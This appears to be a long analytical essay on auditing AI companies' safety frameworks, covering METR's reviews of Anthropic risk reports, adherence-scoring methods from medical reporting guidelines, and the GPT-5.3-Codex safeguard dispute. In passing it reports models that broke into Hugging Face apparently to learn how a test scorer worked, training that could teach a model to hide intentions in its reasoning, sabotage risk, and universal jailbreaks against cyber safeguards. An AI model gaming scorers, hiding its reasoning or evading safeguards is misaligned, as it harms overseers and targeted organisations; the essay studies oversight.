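An inspector with access could have read the prototype's test results, but would still have had to decide what "all severity levels" means. A similar problem came up in February, when critics claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. An inspector could have tested for that ability, but OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about how to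 read the framework's wording.

Companies can choose to publish information about internal models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers a model it hasn't released, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of Anthropic's report but hadn't done so, so readers again had only the company's account.

### What outside reviewers have found

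Some outsiders have already had privileged access. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's reviewers read the unredacted report and other internal material, and agreed in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

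The reviewers also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training hadn't directly penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions rather than drop them. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Someone checking the published report against a checklist could not have discovered this.

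METR's reviewers wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had spoken to only one by the time they published. They couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models. When they asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic said it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR therefore had little evidence beyond the company's own statements about whether it had followed its framework.

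In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and concluded that publishing them would do the company some harm without greatly improving public understanding, although it could safely have released part of one. Ordinary readers can't judge this because they can't see the passages. Anthropic also told the reviewers privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The model had probably done worse on it than reported, which was mildly reassuring about the model but made METR suspect that other experiments had undetected problems too.

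Anyone could have made one of the review's sharpest criticisms without special access, by comparing Anthropic's report with the public system card. In the report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, five of them had originally called this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

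In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The reviewers agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. They judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Under a checklist, Anthropic would probably have received credit for presenting evidence and reaching a conclusion, whether or not the evidence supported the conclusion.

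After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and let them speak to staff (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This access let them establish that the models had mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, correcting a common account that the models' main aim was to steal the answers. But OpenAI restricted the investigation to 7–13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI also describes the work as an assessment of the models' behaviour, which is separate from whether the company followed its own framework.

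### Consent, cost and the need for a list

All of these reviews depended on the company's permission. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the March review entirely. It used its editorial control only to have METR make one minor point less revealing, and METR hopes that future agreements will limit companies to redactions. Even so, a reviewer that needs the company's permission for its next review has a reason to soften its criticism.

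Voluntary inspection also misses the companies that most need it, since they can refuse. Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible developers will bear the costs while careless ones avoid them. They also found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. Until Illinois's compulsory audits begin, the price alone will keep inspection rare. The cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' scheme costs about $300,000, compared with a few dollars for the *AI Transparency Atlas*.

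Outsiders also can't repeat an inspection the way they can repeat a document check. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of those answers, though this may be more reasonable than trusting Anthropic.

An inspector also has to know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with its stated policies, so someone must first turn those policies into a list of commitments. A document check produces that list and identifies the commitments that the system card doesn't show were either met or broken. If the card doesn't report a promised biological weapons test, the inspector can ask for that test's logs at the start. An audit costs $300,000 or more, so inspectors shouldn't spend the first week working out what the company promised.

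## The companies' case for judgement and limited disclosure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google see their frameworks as guides to judgement that have to change as the evidence does. Auditing against a list of commitments instead treats a framework a bit like a contract, with terms that a company either met or didn't. The companies also hold that some results are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, that one evaluation can cover several similar models, and that a company can keep a promise to report in a document other than the system card. Most of this is reasonable, but outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

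### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

In 2023, Anthropic built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company had to have in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

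When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that parts of the earlier policy had worked. It said the need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to build better classifiers for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it had switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The thresholds, however, turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but a pass doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. In such cases the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the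 risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the higher levels might call for safeguards that no company can build alone. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

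Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to alone. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

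In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, Anthropic employee Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". But Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

The argument from ambiguity is easier to accept, because outsiders can see many of the same test results and how inconclusive they are. The argument from competition requires more trust, because it depends on how soon rivals will have comparable models and how good their safeguards are, which Anthropic expects it often won't know. It is also uncomfortable if every company adopts it, since each could then justify its release by pointing to the least careful competitor. Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. If such a comparison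 plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must explain the comparison in its Risk Report and get explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Outside opinion on the change is divided. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, describing the weaker pause commitments at Anthropic and its rivals as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

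A company with discretion can still choose caution. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Outside certain competitive situations, though, its policy says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. If Anthropic had decided against one, an auditor would have struggled to show a breach.

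### Discretion at OpenAI and Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) states that the company may change its approach as it learns more, and that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Some of its narrower clauses matter more to an auditor. Google recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but it can accept a different level that it judges adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider that equally capable public models have few safeguards, which makes the risk added by its own release look small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

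Google has reasons for each of these, and a fixed alert threshold would be a nuisance if harmless models kept triggering it. But Google doesn't promise to publish its alert thresholds or tell anyone when it changes them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that the latest version is an improvement overall but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

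In its Governance Framework, OpenAI reserves discretion mainly over whether a model has reached a threshold. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, along with its tiers for loss of control, except for risks from AI self-improvement. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its reply to critics over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that it has also used its discretion less cautiously, since it interpreted a requirement for safeguards as not applying.

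A reader can check whether a system card states a verdict and gives reasons for it, but not whether the staff who made the judgement weighed the evidence fairly or would have reached the same verdict about a competitor's model.

### What the industry thinks is safe to publish

The most detailed industry guidance on withholding results is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which came out of discussions among the Forum's member companies and other experts. It addresses information hazards, where published details could help someone cause harm, and attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a kind of misuse they might not have considered. The brief sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers.

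| Tier | Usually in this tier | In this tier unless the results make it too sensitive, or safe to share more widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific field; outline of methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed methods | Full threat models (specific accounts of how an attack could happen); detailed interpretation of results; techniques for enhancing the model's abilities |
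| 3. Private, mainly the developer and sometimes government | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |

The companies being audited helped to write these tiers, yet the public tier contains a surprising amount. It includes one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed. Reed and colleagues found no such examples in the three system cards they examined from spring 2025, all from members of the Frontier Model Forum. The companies can't easily defend that omission as standard caution, because the Forum had recommended publishing an example that March. Reed and colleagues also found no full account of how testers drew out the models' abilities. The companies have a better defence for this omission, because the Forum puts such details in the second tier, though it acknowledges in its brief that many experts would make them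 public.

The right-hand column creates a problem for auditors because a company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk if a model turns out to be dangerous. A company that follows the guidance could therefore have a lower adherence rate for its most dangerous model than for a harmless one, even if it is equally honest about both.

The brief also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that outsiders need the evidence to test the claim, and that if the claim is true, the evidence should contain less that could help an attacker. An auditor can therefore treat "too dangerous to publish" as a weak reason for leaving out results when a card states that the model is well below a biological threshold.

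### How to code a withheld result

Suppose a company has promised to publish the results of a biological weapons test, but reports in its system card only that it ran the test, explaining that the score would help attackers. The auditor should code this as partial fulfilment, because coding it as a success would hide the missing score, and treating it the same as silence would give the company no credit for disclosing the gap. The auditor can then calculate a strict adherence rate, which counts partial fulfilment as failure, and a lenient one, which counts it as success.

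| Code | What the card contains | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | The promised result | Met | Met |
| Withheld with a reason | A statement that the company left the result out, and why | Not met | Met |
| Withheld without a reason | A statement that the company left the result out | Not met | Not met |
| Not mentioned | Nothing about the result | Not met | Not met |

A hypothetical card has 20 applicable items. It reports 12, withholds four with a reason and doesn't mention the other four. Its rate is 60% on the strict reading and 80% on the lenient one. If the company adds a stock sentence about public safety for each of the four missing results, the lenient rate rises to 100% while the strict rate stays at 60%. The auditor should publish both rates because a company can so easily raise the lenient one.

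The code also has to fit the wording of the promise. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports as long as it discloses each redaction. It also aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be "very high-level". Disclosing a redaction keeps the promise on either reading. But if a company promised to publish a result with no exceptions, withholding it breaks the promise, even for a good reason.

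It also helps to record whether the reason for withholding information is safety or commercial, since the two call for different checks. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic gave both kinds of reason in a general statement covering all the redactions, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which redaction. An auditor can check a safety reason by seeing whether the Forum's tiers classify that type of information as public, or whether another company has published the equivalent detail. Commercial reasons are harder to test, because only the company knows what the information is worth to its rivals. For a specific weakness in a model, the Forum suggests that wider sharing may be possible once the developer has fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. An auditor can ask for the result then.

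Only someone who has read the hidden text, as METR has with the five passages removed from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, can establish whether it is dangerous or valuable. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. It also requires a public review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. In both cases, Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies largely decide whether a review is required.

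According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of the August 2026 Risk Report omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model's review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of its conflict of interest. This is better than no check, but readers must trust both Anthropic and its model. thezvi, who was initially sceptical of Risk Reports, found this one moderately reassuring, on the assumption that the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

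Outsiders with more access could test that assumption. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Assessors in the pilot work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

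### One evaluation for several models

Companies release new model versions so often that repeating every test for each one would waste effort, particularly when a version differs only in speed or tone. All three companies allow for this. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". OpenAI doesn't consider it necessary to update its internal Model Report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice.

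Google has the most developed rule. It treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. After fully assessing the first version, it reassesses a later one only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares each later version with the last one that had a full assessment, which is a good safeguard because a series of small improvements could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering a new test.

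An auditor can check whether the card for a new version names the model whose results it relies on, whether those results are public, and whether the company gives a reason for grouping the two. General benchmark scores are a rough test of that reason. If a company calls two models similar but advertises a big jump in coding or science, it should explain the discrepancy. The scores aren't conclusive, though, since a model could improve at coding without getting better at helping someone make a weapon, and the company still decides whether a change is "material".

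### Promises kept in another document

OpenAI's promise to publish details of its assessments at launch allows for "other reporting" as well as system cards, so an auditor who read only the card could accuse the company of breaking a promise it had kept elsewhere. Anthropic puts its fullest analysis in Risk Reports, and wrote in July that it aims to hold these to a higher standard of thoroughness than its system cards.

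The claim that a result is reported in another document is the easiest part of the companies' case to check, provided that document is public. The auditor can search the company's site, record where and when the result appeared, and note whether the card referred to it. A result that appears in a Risk Report five months after launch is still useful, but it doesn't satisfy a promise to publish at launch, and it comes too late for anyone who had to decide before then whether to use the model. If the company says the result is in a confidential report to a regulator, the reader can check only that the company made this claim.

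### Declaring a deviation

Medicine has an established way to combine a fixed plan with room for judgement. Investigators may depart from a trial's protocol when necessary, for instance if too few patients enrol, but under the CONSORT reporting guidelines they should report and explain important changes made after the trial began. Readers can then judge whether the change was sensible or whether the investigators switched to an outcome that made the treatment look better.

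Anthropic's policy has a similar rule for safeguards described in a Risk Report. The company must either keep to the description or track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", including temporary ones. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Governance Framework, with its justifications, in a changelog within 30 days. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's record of its safety goals, shows what a good declaration looks like. For an internal red-teaming goal, it preserves the wording set in February, the target date of January 2027, and the date in October when Anthropic judged that it had met the goal.

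The timing of a change matters as much as the explanation. Readers of clinical trials are rightly suspicious when investigators change the main outcome after seeing the data, and a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it invites the same suspicion. In July, Anthropic specified that its threshold for automated research wouldn't be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. It said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is plausible, and because Anthropic dated and published the change, an auditor can apply both definitions to the next model and see whether the verdict differs.

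The comparison with medicine is less favourable to the companies on undeclared changes. Outside bodies run trial registries, so investigators can't quietly rewrite the record of what they planned. An AI company keeps the record of its own internal safeguards and decides which deviations are noteworthy. Anthropic does commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but its policy doesn't commit it to publishing the findings.

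## Can framework commitments be turned into checkable items?

An auditor has to establish what a company promised before deciding whether it kept a promise, withheld a result or departed from its plan. Companies write their frameworks as prose rather than checklists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, mixes firm promises with definitions, aspirations and examples, sometimes in the same paragraph. The auditor has to turn this prose into items, each a single question that a coder can answer by reading the system card. Most promises to report something are fairly easy to convert, but promises that depend on a condition are much harder. In February 2026, one such condition led to a public dispute over whether OpenAI had broken California's SB 53.

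### From a sentence to an item

OpenAI makes this promise about model releases in the public disclosures section of its Preparedness Framework: "if the model is beyond a High threshold, we will include information about safeguards". High is the lower of two danger levels in each of the framework's three tracked categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The promise is worth checking because OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it introduced its newer Governance Framework in May.

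The auditor starts by splitting the text into single commitments. OpenAI's sentence about testing scope, evaluations and reasons for deployment contains several. One is a promise to publish any other context that was decisive, which outsiders can't check because only OpenAI knows what else mattered. The safeguards sentence contains one commitment, but it can produce up to three items, one for each category.

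For each commitment, the auditor then records how strong it is, what triggers it, who has to act and what evidence would satisfy it.

| Field | Entry for the safeguards promise |
|---|---|
| Strength | "Will" |
| Trigger | A major deployment of a model beyond a High threshold |
| Actor | OpenAI |
| Required evidence | A public description of the safeguards for that category |
| Exception | OpenAI may redact or summarise where necessary, for example for safety or to protect intellectual property |

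The strength of a commitment matters because a company can't break a promise that it "may" do something. OpenAI's Governance Framework says its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which will be true whatever the company does. The auditor should record such statements but leave them out of the adherence rate, where they would always count as successes.

The verb can also make a promise look firmer than it is. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it "will" work with outside evaluators, but only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only when evaluators are available and the work is feasible. OpenAI could go years without using an outside evaluator and still keep this promise. The auditor therefore needs to note who decides whether a commitment has been triggered.

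An item should be a question that a coder can answer by pointing to a passage, such as "Does the card describe the safeguards OpenAI has put in place against cyber misuse?" The question "Are the safeguards adequate?" would not work, because two careful coders could read the same pages and disagree.

Next the coder decides whether the item applies to the release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model released that February, reports that the company treats the model as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and rules out High for self-improvement, so two of the three items apply. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the cybersecurity threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. A very literal coder could therefore argue that the cybersecurity item doesn't apply, because nobody had shown the model to be "beyond"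 the threshold. It's more sensible to accept the company's designation, but the codebook should contain that rule before anyone opens a card.

Some triggers are harder to judge. Model Republic describes Google's update in the same month to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. A coder could reasonably call a 53-point jump material, but the framework leaves that judgement to Google.

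If the item applies, the coder gives it one of five codes. "Reported" and "withheld with a reason" keep the meanings already given, and "partly reported" means that the card contains only some of the required evidence. "Not found" covers evidence that the card doesn't mention, as well as omissions that the company admits but doesn't explain. "Undecidable" means that the commitment has two reasonable readings that lead to different results. "Partly reported" and "withheld with a reason" count as success only on the lenient reading.

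GPT-5.3-Codex is coded "reported" for cyber safeguards. OpenAI describes the model's safety training, two-stage monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and a programme that gives verified users more access. It calls this a public summary of an internal report and says the other details could, among other things, help attackers. The commitment allows OpenAI to publish a summary for safety reasons. If it had promised to publish the full report, the right code would be "withheld with a reason".

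For biological and chemical safeguards, "partly reported" fits better. OpenAI writes that it is applying the same safeguards as for its other models at this level, but it doesn't describe them or name a document that does. If the auditor splits the promise into two items, the card satisfies one on the strict reading and both on the lenient one.

### How medical researchers score items with several parts

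The same problem comes up with TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for studies of medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Researchers who measured adherence to other guidelines used different numbers of items and different scoring rules, so their results were hard to compare. To avoid this, Heus, Damen and colleagues published a standard scoring form for TRIPOD in *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines* (2019).

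TRIPOD has 22 main items, ten of which have lettered parts. Heus and colleagues split these into "adherence elements", each a statement that a coder can mark as "yes", "no", "referenced" or "not applicable". For example, item 5a requires key details of where a study took place, and they divided it into separate elements for the type of setting, the number of centres and their location. In general, a paper gets credit for an item only if it passes every element that applies. A paper that reports the setting and the number of centres, but not even the country they are in, scores zero on 5a.

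The form, *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, also has rules for information kept in another document, which auditors of system cards will often encounter. Authors can satisfy item 5a by explicitly referring readers to another publication, but they must describe the source of their data in the paper itself. Similarly, an auditor could let OpenAI refer readers to a named earlier card for its biological safeguards but require new test results to appear with the release.

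In the other situation, the authors don't mention something that may not have happened. For example, they pass Item 9, which covers missing data, if they state that no data were missing, and the follow-up questions about how they filled the gaps don't apply. They fail if they don't mention missing data at all. Under the equivalent rule for system cards, a company that skipped a test because an earlier result covered the new model would have to say so.

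Sixteen people, from doctoral students to senior editors, piloted the TRIPOD form. Three of its authors then scored six studies in duplicate and discussed with the whole team the items that repeatedly caused trouble. Items that called for interpretation, sometimes signalled by phrases such as "if relevant" or "if applicable", were the hardest to score. Anyone auditing safety frameworks faces the same difficulty, because the frameworks are full of phrases like "where necessary" and "when available and feasible". The form has proved useful enough that *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, updates it for a newer version of TRIPOD.

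Heus and colleagues also advise recording every element separately, so that researchers can later change how they combine the elements without rereading the papers. In an audit of system cards, a company or critic who disliked a scoring rule could then recalculate the result under another one.

### What a single rate hides

An adherence rate, the number of satisfied items divided by the number of applicable ones, is convenient, but medical researchers often prefer to report results item by item, and some don't calculate a total at all. Heus and colleagues point out that omitting the total prevents an objective comparison between studies.

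Totals call for caution because very different reports can have the same total. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* gives results for 170 prediction models, in publications that met a median of 44% of the TRIPOD items. Reporting varied widely between items. Researchers reported six of the items for at least 75% of the models and ten for less than 25%. They gave an overall interpretation of the results for 96% of the models.

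A total also usually weights every item equally. A company could earn three points by publishing its testing schedule, naming its safety committee and linking to its framework, and lose only one for leaving out its biological weapons results. Readers can also mistake a high total for a mark of quality, so Heus and colleagues point them to a separate tool for judging the studies themselves.

As with CONSORT, the adherence rate depends heavily on which items count as applicable. *Methodological quality of radiomic-based prognostic studies in gastric cancer* applied TRIPOD to 22 papers, which satisfied an average of 20.45 of its 35 items, or 58%. After the reviewers excluded seven items, the rate was 73%. Six of the seven apply only to studies that validate a model on new data, and the other requires details of treatment "if relevant". The exclusions look reasonable, but they alone raised the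 rate by 15 percentage points.

Auditors of system cards face the same kind of choice. Suppose a framework produces ten items that apply to a release. The card satisfies six and lacks two, and the other two are undecidable.

| Scoring choice | Calculation | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the undecidable items | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Count the undecidable items as failures | 6 of 10 | 60% |
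| Count the undecidable items as successes | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Leave them out and split one satisfied item into four satisfied items | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| Leave them out and split one missing item into four missing items | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Leave them out and give each missing item triple weight | 6 of 12 | 50% |

The same card can score anywhere from 50% to 82% depending on the scoring rules, and each choice of rules is defensible. An auditor who picked the rules after reading the card could make the company look good or bad without miscoding any item.

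An auditor can guard against this by publishing the codebook before coding begins. For splitting, the auditor can also follow the TRIPOD method and record the parts separately but count the original commitment once. In the example, the rate would then stay at 75% however finely the auditor divided either commitment. But a company that reports three of four promised results would get the same strict score as one that reports none, so the auditor needs to publish the codes for the parts too.

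I would be wary of weighting the items. Most people would agree that biological weapons results matter more than the date of a committee meeting, but not on how much more, and the choice of weights can easily decide the ranking. An unweighted rate, with the most important items listed beside it, gives readers the same information and lets them weigh the items themselves.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

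OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 was its first launch of a model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level. Whether the allegation is correct depends entirely on how one row of a table is read.

In that row, OpenAI sets out the High cyber threshold, the associated risks and the safeguards it calls for in separate columns. The safeguards column includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy. Autonomy appears in the risks column, where OpenAI describes how a model that could get around its monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability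 to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column by itself, which made a High cyber rating enough to require the protections. OpenAI read the columns together, which limited the requirement to models that also had long-range autonomy. In the system card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cyber capability. Much further down, it added that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had always meant the narrower requirement.

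The Midas Project's reading fits the table more naturally. OpenAI put other conditions, such as "for external deployment", in the safeguards column, so a reader would expect a condition about autonomy there too. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

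But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post critical of OpenAI, noted the ambiguity in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, so OpenAI didn't invent it to get out of trouble. The post listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cyber capability. A footnote explained that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear".

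| Reading | Does the item apply to GPT-5.3-Codex? | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: High cyber capability is enough | Yes, if OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale | Not found |
| OpenAI: the model must also have long-range autonomy | No, if OpenAI is right about the model's abilities | Not applicable |
| Both readings are reasonable | Unclear | Undecidable |

The rating is "not found" even though OpenAI described some protections, including a system that monitored its staff's use of Codex. OpenAI wrote that this system checked activity only after the fact, and so wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. Alternatively, the framework allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe because it can't act autonomously, but OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

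That admission is also a problem for OpenAI's own reading, because "not applicable" is correct only if the model lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts both supported the view that it did. The evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage cyber scenarios in one outside test, but US government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cyber because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary.

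OpenAI also had not promised to publish the results that would settle the question. Its disclosure promise covers the tracked categories, which don't include long-range autonomy (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

The best code is "undecidable", with the other two codes published beside it. To keep coders from using "undecidable" to avoid hard decisions, the auditor should require them to cite framework passages that support each reading, preferably before they see the card. Any explanation the company issues with the release belongs in the notes but shouldn't settle the code. If it did, a company could reinterpret any promise when it became inconvenient.

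The dispute is also a good argument against relying on the total. If an audit has 19 other applicable items and the card satisfies 15 of them, the rate is 79% (15 of 19) on OpenAI's reading and 75% (15 of 20) on the Midas Project's. An alleged breach of state law would therefore lower the total by only four percentage points.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, and Nolan observed that this would seem to meet OpenAI's own condition about autonomy. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now. Both readings lead to the same result for a model with that ability and a High cyber rating, so a coder could no longer call the item undecidable.

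### Vague promises are easy to keep

A company can raise its adherence rate by promising less. It can also raise it by wording its promises so vaguely that nobody can show a breach. This is the most serious objection to the method, and better coding won't remove it.

Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards at the High level should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this "super vague", and the GPT-5.3-Codex card supports that criticism. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's main cyber safeguards and found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably got past it on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because attackers would struggle to find such jailbreaks and would still be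 monitored if they did. This may be right, since the safeguard was one of several. But a coder can check only that OpenAI reached a conclusion and gave reasons, and the framework sets no number of jailbreaks that would have ruled that conclusion out.

Model Republic makes a similar complaint about the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy SB 53. The article argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it "to be easy to pass".

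Companies that make precise promises run a greater risk of being found to break them. In August 2025, xAI published a framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Model Republic, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see the mismatch because xAI had named a test and a number. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", no one could have shown a mismatch, and its adherence rate would have been higher.

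An audit can deal with this by measuring how specific the promises are and publishing the result next to the adherence rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, is the fullest attempt to grade the frameworks themselves. It draws its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and includes the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores across the twelve frameworks.

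Scores run from 0%, when a company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, when it meets the highest standard. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". The scores given here are from the 2026 revision of the paper and differ from those in the earlier version. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. Google DeepMind got 20%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

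These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. A better benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. Most companies could therefore be far more specific while promising only what a competitor has already put in writing.

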